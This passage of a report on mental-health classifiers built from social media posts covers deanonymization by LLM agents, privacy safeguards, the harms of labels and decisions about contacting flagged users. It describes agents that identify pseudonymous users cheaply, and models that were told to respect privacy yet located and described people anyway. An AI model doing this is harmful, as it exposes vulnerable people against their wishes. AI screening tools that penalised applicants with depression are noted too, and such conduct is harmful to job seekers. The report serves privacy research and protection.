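*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model can infer from ordinary posts. A system based on GPT-4 analysed the histories of 250 pseudonymous Reddit users, who had an average of 857 comments each, about as many as Ruth. It inferred an average of 86 personal attributes per user, such as occupation, location, health conditions and family problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferences and accepted nearly all of them, but they could judge only whether the posts supported an inference, not whether it was true. In a second test, on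 Twitter users with public biographies, between 82% and 91% of the inferences were correct, depending on the model and the group of users. Profiling one Twitter user took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, whereas a person would have needed about an hour.

An inferred profile can help identify someone even if it doesn't include their name. Du and colleagues compared the ten Reddit users with the most identifiable profiles against LinkedIn. They narrowed each user down to fewer than five people, and one of them to a single person.

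In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an agent, a language model that can search the web and decide its own next steps. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. It cost $1 to $4 per person. At that price, trying to identify all 9,210 users labelled as depressed in RSDD, the 2017 Reddit dataset, would cost about $9,000 to $37,000.

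Other tests used interviews. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, which in some cases identified the scientist. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined the full set and also built a test with known answers, using 822 invented interviews based on facts about real people.

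| Study | People the models tried to identify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users with public LinkedIn links | 67% named, and 90% of the names correct |
| Lermen and colleagues | Two smaller groups of Reddit users | 25–52% named, and 72–90% of the names correct |
| Lermen and colleagues | 5,000 Reddit users, each with their history split into two "accounts" | About a third matched, with 99% of matches correct |
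| Wen and Li | Real people behind 822 invented interviews | 47–48% named by each of the five best set-ups |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviewees | 3.4% named and verified |

The rates vary mainly because the groups of people were different. The Hacker News users had put their real names online, and the invented interviews were based on people who had linked to their own web pages. The 1,250 interviewees were a more ordinary group, but their 3.4% rate is probably too low because Wen and Li could count only matches they could verify. Lermen and colleagues chose not to test truly pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News accounts for ethical reasons, so their results don't give a rate for people like Ruth.

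Encouragingly, Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who disclosed more sensitive matters tended to reveal fewer identifying details. But part of this pattern may come from the scoring. The researchers averaged fixed scores for each type of attribute, so writing a lot about family trauma lowers a user's average identifiability score even if she has also named her town and her job.

People who post more are easier to identify. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, models tried to match comments in a general film forum with comments by the same people in specialist ones, using only the users' opinions of films. The models found 3% of the matches for users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In both cases, 90% of the proposed matches were correct. Depression datasets favour people with long posting histories. Yates and colleagues,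 for example, dropped any user with fewer than 100 posts before the diagnosis post. Longer histories help train a classifier, but they also give an intruder more material to match.

Refusals to name people offer limited protection. When Wen and Li instructed the models to respect privacy, the share of people they named fell from 75% to 22% in a sample. But of the answers that withheld a name, 37% came after the model had already found it during its search, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details.

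### What the safeguards leave exposed

Benton and colleagues wrote their 2017 protocols for computer scientists with little experience of health research. They offer a range of precautions matched to a study's risk, and acknowledge that perfect anonymity may be impossible because searching for a single message can often reveal its author. For publication, they advise removing usernames and profile pictures, and paraphrasing sensitive posts or inventing examples.

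Recent studies largely avoid quoting posts word for word. Aladağ and colleagues paraphrased even the examples in their supplement. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) quotes no post word for word, and its researchers shared neither usernames nor raw posts. Paraphrasing protects only the people quoted, and only if it goes far enough. Search engines can match meaning as well as exact words, so a team should search for its own paraphrases before publishing them. The team's files still contain the original text, which Aladağ and colleagues, like nearly all other researchers, needed for the analysis.

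A pseudonym does little to protect someone whose story is well known. *Platformized visibility and diverse discourses of depression discussions on Weibo* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses pseudonyms for a celebrity, a student and another user whose posts it studies, but also describes the events that brought them to public attention. A reader who followed the news at the time could probably name at least one of them.

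A team can go further and rewrite the posts. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 of the Anthropic interviews that models had already traced to a person or a small group. After standard software had removed names, dates and similar details, models could still trace between 26 and 40 of them. Their own method, in which a language model finds and replaces revealing passages, cut this to between zero and seven, but lost about a quarter of the information an analyst would want. A depression classifier might lose more, because rewriting can change the details of wording it relies on, such as how often someone writes "I".

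Simply asking a language model to rewrite a text is less safe than a more structured approach. *Anonpsy* (2026) compares the two on psychiatric case descriptions. Human raters gave the plain rewrites an average of 2.8 and the structured ones 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognise the patient. Ruth faces this risk too, because her brother might recognise her from a story that no search engine could trace.

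Altering timestamps would make matches like those in the CLPsych study harder. But if a team shifts all of Ruth's comments by the same number of days, the gaps between them stay the same and still form a pattern. Keeping only the date removes most of that pattern, but makes it impossible to calculate the insomnia index, which compares night-time posts with daytime ones. A team could calculate such measures first and then delete the exact times. None of these steps protects Ruth's identity if the dataset still contains searchable text.

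Data-use agreements rely on researchers' promises. Benton and colleagues advise that anyone who receives sensitive data should commit to the same protections as the original team, and perhaps get their own ethics approval. Yates and colleagues share RSDD only with researchers who agree not to contact or identify the users. They judged the risks to be minimal, which was easier to defend in 2017, when identifying thousands of users would have taken years of work. An agreement gives honest researchers a clear rule, but it cannot prevent someone from stealing the data, and the original team may never learn that a researcher has broken it.

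Agreements also need updating for language models. A researcher who pastes Ruth's comments into a commercial model sends them to another company, perhaps without thinking of this as sharing data. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a more recent CLPsych competition. The team avoided outside services that would have required sending the posts off its own computers.

Keeping the data in one place gives a team more control than relying on an agreement. Benton and colleagues suggest encrypted drives, restricted accounts and, for the riskiest data, a computer with no connection to outside networks. They also suggest storing labels separately from posts, so that someone who steals one file doesn't get both. Harrigian and Dredze kept their data on a remote server that only approved users could open, and removed usernames and web links from the tweets before anyone read them.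 Approved users can still recognise someone or copy what they see, and secure storage doesn't protect the original posts, which remain online.

Synthetic posts, which a language model writes to resemble real ones, have no human author but can still expose real people. A model can reproduce passages from the texts it learned from. *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy* (2026) checked for such copying in synthetic psychiatric reports, and all three models passed. Even newly worded text can identify someone if the facts are real. In Wen and Li's test, language models wrote every interview using details from real people's lives, and other models still named about half of those people. Researchers can invent the facts too, but their classifier may then learn a stereotype of depression. *SynSym* (2026) reviews earlier work in which synthetic texts improved classifiers when combined with real data,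 so researchers still need real posts.

### Deleting data and honouring deleted posts

The 2017 protocols contain no rule on when to delete a dataset or the models trained on it. Deletion is the surest protection for the copy a team holds, and the #ActuallyAutistic researchers chose it, but it doesn't remove copies other people have made. If the classifier has stored fragments of the posts, the team needs to delete it too. A team that sets a deletion date before collecting any data can write that date into its data-use agreements, so that recipients must also delete their copies.

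The protocols also don't cover posts that users later delete. Ruth may regret her comment about her diagnosis and remove it, but a dataset collected the month before will still contain it. Benton and colleagues suggest letting people opt out by giving their account name, but people who delete posts don't know that a researcher has a copy, so they have no reason to opt out.

Researchers can share only the identification numbers of posts, so that each new team has to download the text from the platform and cannot get anything users have removed. However, the numbers lead directly to the users' accounts, so this method cannot hide who wrote the posts. The dataset also changes as people leave. The original CLPsych data had nearly two controls for every depression account, but the relinked version had more than two depression accounts for every control. Deletions were probably only part of the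 reason, but testing a classifier on the two versions would still mean testing it on quite different groups.

A research team that keeps its own copy of the posts could check at intervals which ones are still online and delete the rest, but it would need a list of which account each code stands for. The CLPsych organisers erased their list to protect users, which made it harder to honour deletions. A reasonable compromise is for someone outside the team to hold the list, run the checks and pass on only the codes of posts to remove. If the team has already shared the data, it must also replace the old copies, so that nobody can compare the two versions and see which posts people deleted.

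### Privacy and the checking of results

Nearly every one of these safeguards makes it harder for other researchers to check a study. Benton and colleagues strongly encourage sharing data where the risk allows it, so that others can repeat the analysis and find new uses for the data. Errors in this field are often in the labels, and someone has to read the posts to find them. Harrigian and Dredze discovered the fan accounts and horoscopes because they had access to the CLPsych posts. They also found strong evidence of depression in three of the 83 supposedly healthy controls whose original tweets their annotator read. They could not have learned any of this from a published accuracy figure. People whose posts were used to build a classifier also have an interest in proper testing, particularly if someone may later use it on them.

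Lermen and colleagues, by contrast, released neither their profiles nor their code, because doing so "would do more harm than is warranted by strict reproducibility concerns". They point out that research on older kinds of data found that withholding the data was the only generally effective defence against re-identification, and they think written posts now need similar caution. A leak is permanent, whereas another team can repeat a doubtful study with new participants. Du and colleagues also withheld their Reddit and Twitter data, but promised code for repeating their test on a public set of synthetic profiles, which lets others check the method but not the results for real users.

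Benton and colleagues suggest sharing numbers calculated from each post, or replacing each word with a code, so that nobody can read the text. Another team can then retrain the classifier and confirm the reported accuracy. But that team cannot find the most important errors, such as a depression label based on a post that said "I was diagnosed with depression" as a joke about a football match.

Protecting users' identities conflicts less with checking their labels if outsiders can inspect the posts without taking them away. A team could invite independent researchers to use its secure server, where they would read the posts of a few hundred randomly chosen labelled users and run their own programs on the whole dataset. The researchers would then publish the error rates they found. This takes money and staff time, and the original team has to agree to an inspection that may embarrass it, so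 funders or journals would probably have to require it. The results of 2025 and 2026 make it hard to defend putting raw mental-health posts on an open website, but someone outside the team still needs to check the labels.

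## What a label can do to the person who receives it

Once the label "depressed" leaves a research team's files, it may reach Ruth's brother, his employer or a program that chooses what he sees online. Its effect depends on whether it is correct and who knows about it. Four situations lead to harm in different ways.

| Situation | How the label leads to harm |
|---|---|
| A person learns of a false label | He believes it, reads ordinary tiredness as a symptom and expects to get worse |
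| Others use a false label without his knowledge | They treat him as ill, and he can't correct a mistake he doesn't know about |
| Somebody reveals a correct label against a person's wishes | People she never chose to tell learn of her illness and treat her differently |
| An ill person gets a false all-clear | He feels reassured and puts off seeking help |

Most research on diagnostic labels concerns labels that clinicians gave patients or experimenters gave volunteers. A few small experiments tested how people react when a machine interprets their emotions. None of the experiments described below told people that a classifier had found a mental illness in their posts, so applying their results to such labels takes some guesswork.

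### Believing a false label

If an app wrongly tells Ruth's brother that his posts show signs of depression, the message can change how he sees himself only if he finds it credible. People seem quite willing to believe machines about their feelings. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), a study with 64 participants, used a sensor that measures small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. It presented the readings as a sign of being "stressed", as a sign of being "alert and engaged", or with no interpretation. The interpretation changed how participants judged their own emotions. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about them.

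People can partly believe a reading of their emotions even when it is random. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people wrote about their feelings while a meter displayed random scores for the emotion in their text. Many tested the meter as they typed and still found it slightly accurate. Three wrote as if it might be detecting how they really felt, beyond what their words said.

In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatches, users who were sure how they felt trusted themselves over the watch, although a reading worse than they expected sometimes worried them. A machine's label may therefore most influence someone who is unsure, such as a person wondering whether months of tiredness amount to depression. One interviewee in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025) worried that people who get such a result might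 "self-incorporate that into their identities".

Experimenters have tested how false information about their symptoms affects people who accept it. In *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues reviewed 11 experiments published between 2010 and 2025. In one, participants filled in a symptom questionnaire and a week later had to explain their answers, some of which the researchers had secretly changed to show more distress. Participants accepted the changed answers as their own. When they filled in the questionnaire again a week later, they were more likely to report those symptoms than the ones whose answers the researchers hadn't changed. A second experiment found a similar effect within a single session.

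By contrast, people who read or heard general information about a disorder became more likely to think they had it, but usually did not report more symptoms. This difference matters for depression classifiers because their output is about a particular person, which makes it more like the altered questionnaire than a poster about mental health.

False information can also change how people expect to recover. In another experiment in the review, participants took a bogus biological test that appeared to trace their depressive symptoms to a chemical imbalance in the brain. They were more pessimistic about recovering than people whose test supposedly found no imbalance, and they considered medication more credible than psychotherapy. An app that presents its score as a biological fact might have the same effect, even on someone who is depressed.

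A warning may reduce the risk that people wrongly diagnose themselves after learning about a condition. In one experiment, people who scored below the threshold for probable attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) attended a workshop on its signs. Afterwards, they were more likely to diagnose themselves with ADHD than people who had attended a workshop on sleep. For a third group, the organisers added an explanation of the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom can bring it on or make it worse. Immediately after the workshop, that group's rate of false self-diagnosis was half that of the group taught only about ADHD. Foulkes and colleagues caution that many studies in this area are of low quality, and that participants may sometimes simply have repeated what they had just learned.

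### A large trial of automated feedback

A German trial called DISCOVER gives better evidence of what happens when people learn from software that they may be depressed, although it used a questionnaire instead of posts. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 948 of its participants. All had scored at least 10 on the questionnaire, the PHQ-9, and none had been diagnosed with depression or treated for it in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no result, a standard message reporting "significant depressive symptoms" and recommending a consultation with a professional, or a version of that message tailored to their answers.

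Within days, trained interviewers telephoned the participants to check who met the criteria for major depression. The researchers could then see what happened to people whose positive screening result was wrong. Six months later, between 3.5% and 4.9% of each group had received a diagnosis of depression or burnout from a professional even though the interview had not found major depression. Feedback did not measurably increase these diagnoses, unnecessary treatment or worsening depression.

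Suicidal thoughts were the exception. After one month, they had become more frequent in 6.4% of people who got no feedback, 8.1% of those who got the tailored message and 12.3% of those who got the standard one. The difference between the standard message and no feedback was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it was no longer clear by six months.

The result could be due to chance. Sikorski and colleagues compared eight outcomes in each of two feedback groups with the group that got none, making 16 comparisons. If these were independent and feedback had no effect, the probability of at least one result this strong would be about 15%. But six more people in every 100 having suicidal thoughts is too serious an increase to ignore, and anyone who plans to send such messages should monitor recipients for these thoughts.

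The trial offers only limited reassurance about false labels. Its false positives had reported considerable distress, though they did not meet the criteria for major depression, and they had volunteered for a study of stress and well-being. A classifier can flag someone who has no symptoms and never asked for an assessment, and the trial included nobody like that.

### Relief, sympathy and access to care

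A label can also help the person who gets it. Dolan (2025), in *Psychiatrists describe the “Rumpelstiltskin effect”*, reports on a review article arguing that a clinical diagnosis can bring relief before treatment begins, simply because the condition now has a name. However, Perkins, Ridler and colleagues, in *Experiencing mental health diagnosis*, reviewed accounts of being diagnosed and found that people described the experience in both positive and negative terms. Foulkes and colleagues write that a professional's diagnosis can help adolescents understand themselves better but can also increase shame and a sense of isolation.

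Labels change how other people respond, too. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 261 and 684 participants, on how people judge someone with very mild problems. Adding a diagnostic label made participants more likely to think the person needed professional treatment. There was some evidence that it also increased empathy and support for special allowances at work, school and home. But it may also have made participants think the person had less control over the problem and was less likely to recover.

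The three experiments in *Label matters* varied whether a description of someone with depressive symptoms used the word "depression" and whether it mentioned a doctor's diagnosis. The word made readers more convinced that the person really had depression only when the description mentioned a doctor's diagnosis. Even then, the word made readers less likely to think that the person had a real medical condition. The pattern was less consistent when the person described was a woman. If these results extend to software, a classifier's label may give people little of the recognition they hope for from a diagnosis.

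There is only weak evidence that a label will lead people to treatment, as supporters of detection mostly hope. The Australian survey *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* asked people about five descriptions of someone at different stages of depression or at risk of it. For two of the descriptions, both of a person who was currently well, respondents who labelled the description as depression were more likely to intend to seek professional help. For the descriptions of major depression, the label made no clear difference, perhaps because the symptoms alone were reason enough to seek help.

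Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. Sikorski and colleagues note that neither of the two randomised trials of feedback after online screening, one of which was their own, showed that the feedback led more people to get proper care or reduced their depression. A classifier's label alone would give people less help than the DISCOVER messages, which included a link for making an appointment and were sent in a country where health insurance covers treatment.

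### A correct label in an employer's hands

Ruth has depression, so the label "depressed" is correct, but she could still lose a job because of it. The best evidence comes from field experiments in which researchers send employers fictional applications that differ only in whether they mention an illness, then count the invitations to interview. Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe reviewed 69 experiments published between 1972 and January 2025 in *Disability discrimination in hiring*, including 33 studies based on applications to real employers.

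| Experiment in the review | What the application mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2003 | Past depression | 13% got a positive response, against 36% without it |
| Belgium, 2016 | Severe depression | Gap of less than 10 percentage points |
| Norway, 2021 | Past mental health problems | Gap of less than 10 percentage points |
| AI models screening applications, 2024 | Depression | Models preferred the applicant without it in 90% of cases |

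The Norwegian experiment, *The mark of mental health problems* (2021), sent 1,398 applications in pairs to 699 employers, with one applicant in each pair disclosing past mental health problems. The penalty for disclosure clearly varies with the country, the job and the wording. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Schwitter and colleagues found that disclosure reduced positive responses by about 40% on average, for mental and physical disabilities alike, but individual results differed widely.

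In other experiments, managers or students who knew they were in a study rated fictional applicants. Most of these studies found no penalty for wheelchair users, although real employers consistently discriminated against them. But applicants with mental illness mostly got lower ratings even in these studies, possibly because people feel less pressure to hide prejudice against mental illness.

All of these applicants disclosed the illness themselves, often to explain a gap in their work history. If an employer bought Ruth's label from a company that scores posts, she would have no chance to add that she has recovered or that her last manager was happy with her work. But the employer might trust a software score less than an applicant's own statement. The experiments show that many employers penalise a disclosed mental illness, but don't measure the penalty for an inferred one.

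Ruth can lose control over who knows about her mental health, even if nobody discriminates against her. She chose to tell strangers on a forum, under a pseudonym and in her own words. If she had told her mother or her manager, she could have chosen when to do it and how much to say. A label attached to her real name takes those choices away, and she can't make people forget it. Even if her mother responds kindly by phoning every evening, Ruth has to live with a conversation she had decided not to start. In the British survey by Ford and colleagues, respondents were more inclined to agree that analysing posts might "out" people as depressed than that it would increase stigma.

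If Ruth's brother were depressed but didn't know it, an employer or advertiser with access to the classifier's output might learn of his illness before he did.

### A false label used out of sight

An employer who relied on a classifier would also turn away people who aren't ill. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a large company, and the classifier from the table of 100 users flags 250 of them, 70 with depression and 180 without. The company would normally interview 30% of applicants but interviews only 20% of those flagged. Flagged applicants then get 50 interviews instead of 75, and about 18 of the 25 lost interviews would have gone to people without depression.

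None of the 18 people would know why they had heard nothing, so they couldn't object. The company wouldn't discover its mistake, because it never sees how well the people it rejected would have done the job. It could use the false label for years without getting any evidence that the label is wrong.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, can have a similar effect without anyone deciding to label people. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes a system that tries to keep users engaged. If depressed users spend longer on sad and hopeless posts, the system learns to show them more, which may worsen their depression. The system may have internally formed the equivalent of a depression label, although no engineer named it that and users cannot ask to see it.

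This mechanism is plausible, but its effect has not been measured. A recommender can also correct some errors that an employer can't. If it wrongly groups Ruth's brother with depressed users and he scrolls past the sad posts, it should soon stop showing them. The correction works less well for someone who is actually depressed, because her attention to the posts counts as evidence that they were good recommendations. It also fails if an advertiser copies the label into a separate customer file that the user's later behaviour never updates.

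Strümke and colleagues want auditors to be able to test for such hidden labels. The auditors would check whether the data contain enough information to reveal a vulnerability, whether the system treats vulnerable people differently, and whether it has formed an internal representation of the vulnerability. The second test is the easiest for an outsider to understand, but auditors could run it only if they knew which users were depressed, and getting that information has its own privacy risks.

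### A false all-clear

A classifier can also miss someone who is ill. If Ruth's brother has felt low for months, he might run his posts through an app that finds no signs of depression. He could then decide he is only tired and cancel a doctor's appointment.

An all-clear is less reliable for someone who checks because they feel low than for a random user. Suppose half the people who check for this reason are depressed, and the app has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Of 100 such people, the app gives an all-clear to 15 of the 50 who are depressed and 40 of the 50 who are not, so about 27% of the people it clears are depressed. If 10% of random users are depressed, the figure for them would be 4%. An app that gives everyone the same message, whatever their reason for checking, will reassure worried people far too much.

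There is little direct evidence on how people react to a label. In the smartwatch study, some users felt better after a reading more positive than their mood, but a few felt that it invalidated their negative emotions. Someone who has finally admitted to feeling ill might likewise take an all-clear as proof that he is exaggerating. But the study measured reactions to data about everyday states and did not test whether people with depression delay treatment after an all-clear.

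If the person never sees the result, the harm depends on what the classifier replaces. When a charity uses a classifier to choose which users see ads for its helpline, the depressed people it misses are no worse off than before, unless the charity pays for the classifier by closing a service they would have used. Hofmann's *What Happens When an Algorithm Labels You As Mentally Ill?* gives a larger example. If health authorities sent counsellors to the areas where posts suggested the most depression, they could neglect poor and rural communities where fewer people post.

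### People who stop posting

People who suspect that software is reading their posts may write differently, whether or not it labels them. A patient interviewed for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* said that automatic collection of data about feelings "might make me kind of self-conscious". Ford and colleagues list changes in social media use among the possible consequences of profiling, but their survey did not measure whether anyone had changed what they posted.

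The survey figures give some idea of the support people could lose. Of the 44 respondents who answered a question about support, 31 said they appreciated getting it from friends on social media when they felt low. Only six of all 183 respondents said they asked for advice or support in public Facebook posts. People already seem reluctant to ask publicly, and the prospect of a permanent label could stop some of those who still do.

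Support forums are more exposed because their purpose is to let people discuss their illness with strangers. If Ruth stops posting in one, she loses other members' replies, and they lose her answers to their questions. People who only read the forum lose those answers too, including those who have never told anyone they are depressed. The members with most to fear from a label, such as a teacher or someone in a custody dispute, would probably leave first. The number of people who leave forums for this reason is unknown and would be hard to measure, because a survey of forum members would miss those who had left.

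Self-censorship would also make classifiers worse. Users who know about the monitoring may avoid the word "depressed" and stop posting at night, which removes signals the software relies on. The labels would then depend partly on whether users knew they were being monitored.

### When an unchecked label becomes a research finding

A label can also mislead people who never meet the person it describes, because researchers can make stronger claims from the same data without checking any more diagnoses. For example, one team may find users who wrote that they had been diagnosed with depression and call them "self-reported depressed users". The next team may download the dataset and call them "depressed users", and a later review may say that software can distinguish depressed people from healthy ones.

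Even careful writers can treat self-reported diagnoses as verified. Strümke and colleagues warn that models built on proxy signals have poor external validity, meaning that the models' results don't hold for other people. In the same part of their paper, they describe a 2014 study as separating "diagnosed" Twitter users from controls, although those users had reported their own diagnoses. They then conclude that machine learning can detect mental health conditions, without repeating the warning.

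Wrong labels can distort findings about depression as well as accuracy scores. Suppose researchers compare how often depressed and other people use the word "alone". If the errors are random within each group, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, the same factor as in the earlier formula for the AUC. With 40% of the depression labels wrong and 13% of the controls depressed, the researchers would see less than half of the true difference. If the errors are not random, the researchers could mistake a difference in openness for an effect of depression.

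Repeating the study on the same dataset won't reveal either problem, because the errors stay the same. A review that counts such repeats as separate confirmations will overstate the evidence. People like Ruth's brother can then encounter the findings as claims about how a depressed person writes.

Later researchers can avoid much of this by keeping the label's original description, such as "users who reported a diagnosis", in their titles and conclusions. Dataset creators can help by publishing known error rates with the data, since someone who downloads a column called "depressed" may never read the paper that explains it.

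### "It is only a probability"

Most of the harms described above occur only after someone sees or acts on a classifier's score, so a team can prevent them by preventing that step. If a program gives Ruth's brother a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 and deletes it before anyone sees it, he hasn't lost a job or learned anything upsetting. Someone who runs a classifier would therefore be partly right to argue that a score harms nobody until someone acts on it.

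But people often stop treating the score as a probability. A threshold turns 0.71 into "depressed", and the employer or advertiser who gets the label may never see the score. The score itself may not be a sound probability. In the earlier example, 0.71 meant only about an 11% chance of depression.

Showing people the actual probability would be more honest, but they may still take it as a diagnosis. *The impact of a coach-guided personalized depression risk communication program*, the plan for a Canadian trial with 1,000 participants, sets the threshold for high risk in men at a 6.5% chance of a major depressive episode, as estimated by an algorithm. A man at that threshold who is told that he is "at high risk" may not realise that his estimated chance of avoiding an episode is 93.5%. The trial combines the risk information with coaching and self-help strategies, so it won't show the effect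 of the number alone.

The words "until someone acts" also imply that a person will decide whether to act. A recommender acts on its scores thousands of times a second, and no employee considers whether to show Ruth another hopeless video, so producing the score and using it are practically the same step.

Two of the harms can occur without anyone acting on a label. People may censor themselves because they suspect monitoring, even if the software has never scored them. If a colleague reads Ruth's label and does nothing, Ruth has still lost control over who knows about her illness.

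A stored score that nobody has read is the hardest case. It is better described as a risk to Ruth's brother than as a harm he has suffered. But he never agreed to that risk, and it lasts as long as the file does. The company may be sold, a thief may copy its data, or a new manager may find a use for old scores. An operator who believes that a score is harmless until used can show it by deleting every score it has no immediate use for.

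## Deciding whether to act on a label

A charity with a list of accounts flagged as depressed can delete the list, write to the people on it or send somebody to their homes. The list may be accurate enough for a message but far too inaccurate for a visit, because a wrong label does more harm when the action is more intrusive. *Leveraging the Web and Social Media to Promote Access to Care* argues that unrequested contact should be proportionate to the actual risk. The table lists actions from least to most intrusive.

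| Action | Accuracy needed | Consent needed | Follow-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | None | Only for the analysis itself | Deletion of the scores |
| General help shown to everyone | None, since nobody needs a label | None | Helplines that answer |
| Private offer of help | Moderate, as a wrong message costs little | Agreement in advance if possible, and an easy way to stop | Someone to answer replies, and checks for harm |
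| Review by a person | Enough to keep the caseload manageable | Notice that staff may read flagged posts | Trained, confidential reviewers |
| Telling a contact | High | The user's own choice of contact | Advice for the contact |
| Telling the police | Strong evidence of immediate danger | Notice in advance, as an emergency may leave no time to ask | Trained responders and later care |
| Use by an advertiser, insurer, employer or state | More than a classifier can give about one person | Explicit, with no penalty for refusing | Reasons and an appeal |

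Help that is open to everyone deserves more attention. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes a hub of mental-health advice that any Facebook or Instagram user can open, so Ruth's brother could use it without anyone calling him depressed.

### The case for contacting people

Services that wait for people to ask for help miss many who need it. *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* gives the screening figures for DISCOVER, the German trial of automated feedback. The participants had volunteered for a study of stress, so they are not typical, but nearly a quarter of those who completed the screening (1,178 of 4,878) had at least moderate symptoms of depression and had received no diagnosis or treatment in the past year.

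The treatment gap is also wide among people who write about suicide. For *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) contacted users of the Chinese platform Weibo whose comments suggested suicidal thoughts. Of the 1,403 who returned usable questionnaires, 90% reported such thoughts and 66% had never had psychological treatment. More than half had not sought help from anyone, including friends and family.

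In an emergency, there may be no time to ask for consent. *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a 22-year-old in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh who posted an Instagram video of an apparent suicide attempt shortly before midnight. Meta alerted the police, who traced his location within five minutes. His parents were at home but did not know anything was wrong. He might have died if the police had needed his permission first.

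Friends and relatives already report people they are worried about, and they make mistakes too. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* therefore argues that an algorithm needs to be only somewhat better than they are to be an improvement. That standard is fair for software that helps to sort friends' reports, but too low for software that scans everybody, including people whose friends saw no reason to worry.

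### Does a message help?

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of sending private messages to flagged users. They monitored comments under the suicide note of a blogger whose page had become a meeting place for people with suicidal thoughts. Over a year, their classifier flagged 12,486 users. Each got a message with a questionnaire, encouragement, hotline details and an offer to talk to a counsellor, and 44% responded in some way.

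The published acceptance rate of 69% covers only the 1,403 people with usable questionnaires, and it counts anyone who chose at least 4 on a 7-point scale, including those who chose the midpoint. The 968 people who accepted the approach are 8% of those who got a message. Among users who wrote back, words about death fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of their posts over the following month. But the study had no comparison group, and people contacted at a very bad moment often improve anyway. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a randomised trial.

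Nobody appears to have run one. In *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) searched two research databases up to September 2025 and found three studies of unrequested messages to adults at risk of suicide. One was the Weibo study. In another, trained volunteers replied to suicidal posts on an Israeli question-and-answer site, and 70% of the 116 responses they got were positive. That figure leaves out anyone who felt spied on and didn't respond.

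The third study was a randomised trial of 772 people who had taken a self-test on a Dutch suicide-prevention website, so software had not flagged them from their posts. Of those who got a message addressing their reasons for not seeking help, 33.1% followed a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got a standard message. There is therefore no controlled evidence that contacting people flagged from their posts helps them.

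The evidence for the helplines themselves is better. Spahn and colleagues found 15 studies of counsellors working by telephone or text. The studies generally reported benefits, such as less distress by the end of the conversation, although most had no comparison group. Getting a flagged person to contact a helpline is difficult. DISCOVER showed that even people who chose to fill in a questionnaire may not act on its result.

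### One list and two possible actions

Suppose the charity's list has 1,350 users, of whom 400 are depressed and 950 are not, as in the earlier example of 10,000 users with 5% prevalence. The charity is choosing between a private message and a police visit. Suppose a message leads 5% of the depressed recipients to get treatment they would otherwise have missed. Suppose also that four people on the list are in immediate danger of suicide, and that visits would save two of them.

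| | Private message | Police visit |
|---|---|---|
| People who could benefit | 400 | 4 |
| People contacted without need | 950 | 1,346 |
| People helped | 20 | 2 |
| Unneeded contacts for each person helped | About 48 | 673 |

These rates are invented, and 5% may be optimistic. Saving two lives could also reasonably justify 1,346 unneeded visits if each caused only a frightening evening, but some visits do more harm. The legal scholar Mason Marks, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), lists unnecessary confinement, violent confrontations with police and increased suicide risk among the dangers of such systems. If two of the 1,350 visits each led to a death, the policy would save no lives on balance.

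A message can also do harm. Sikorski and colleagues found a rise in suicidal thoughts after DISCOVER's standard message, about six more people in every 100, though this may have been due to chance. If the effect was real, sending a similar message to the charity's 400 depressed users would leave about 24 more people with worsening suicidal thoughts, compared with 20 who would get treatment. The charity should test its message in a randomised trial with consenting users before sending it to everyone.

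The charity could also raise the classifier's threshold. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of users without depression would flag about 210 depressed users and 95 others. With the original threshold, the charity would reach 190 more depressed people but send 855 more unneeded messages, or 4.5 for each extra person reached. That may be worthwhile if the message is a short note with a helpline number.

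The same score measures how closely a user resembles depressed users, not whether they are in danger in the next hour, so no threshold makes it a sound basis for a police visit. A trained reviewer could look for that danger. If reviewers referred 20 of the 1,350 accounts to the police, including three of the four people in danger, 17 people would get an unneeded visit instead of 1,346, but the reviewers would miss one person who needed help.

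### Telling a contact: Samaritans Radar

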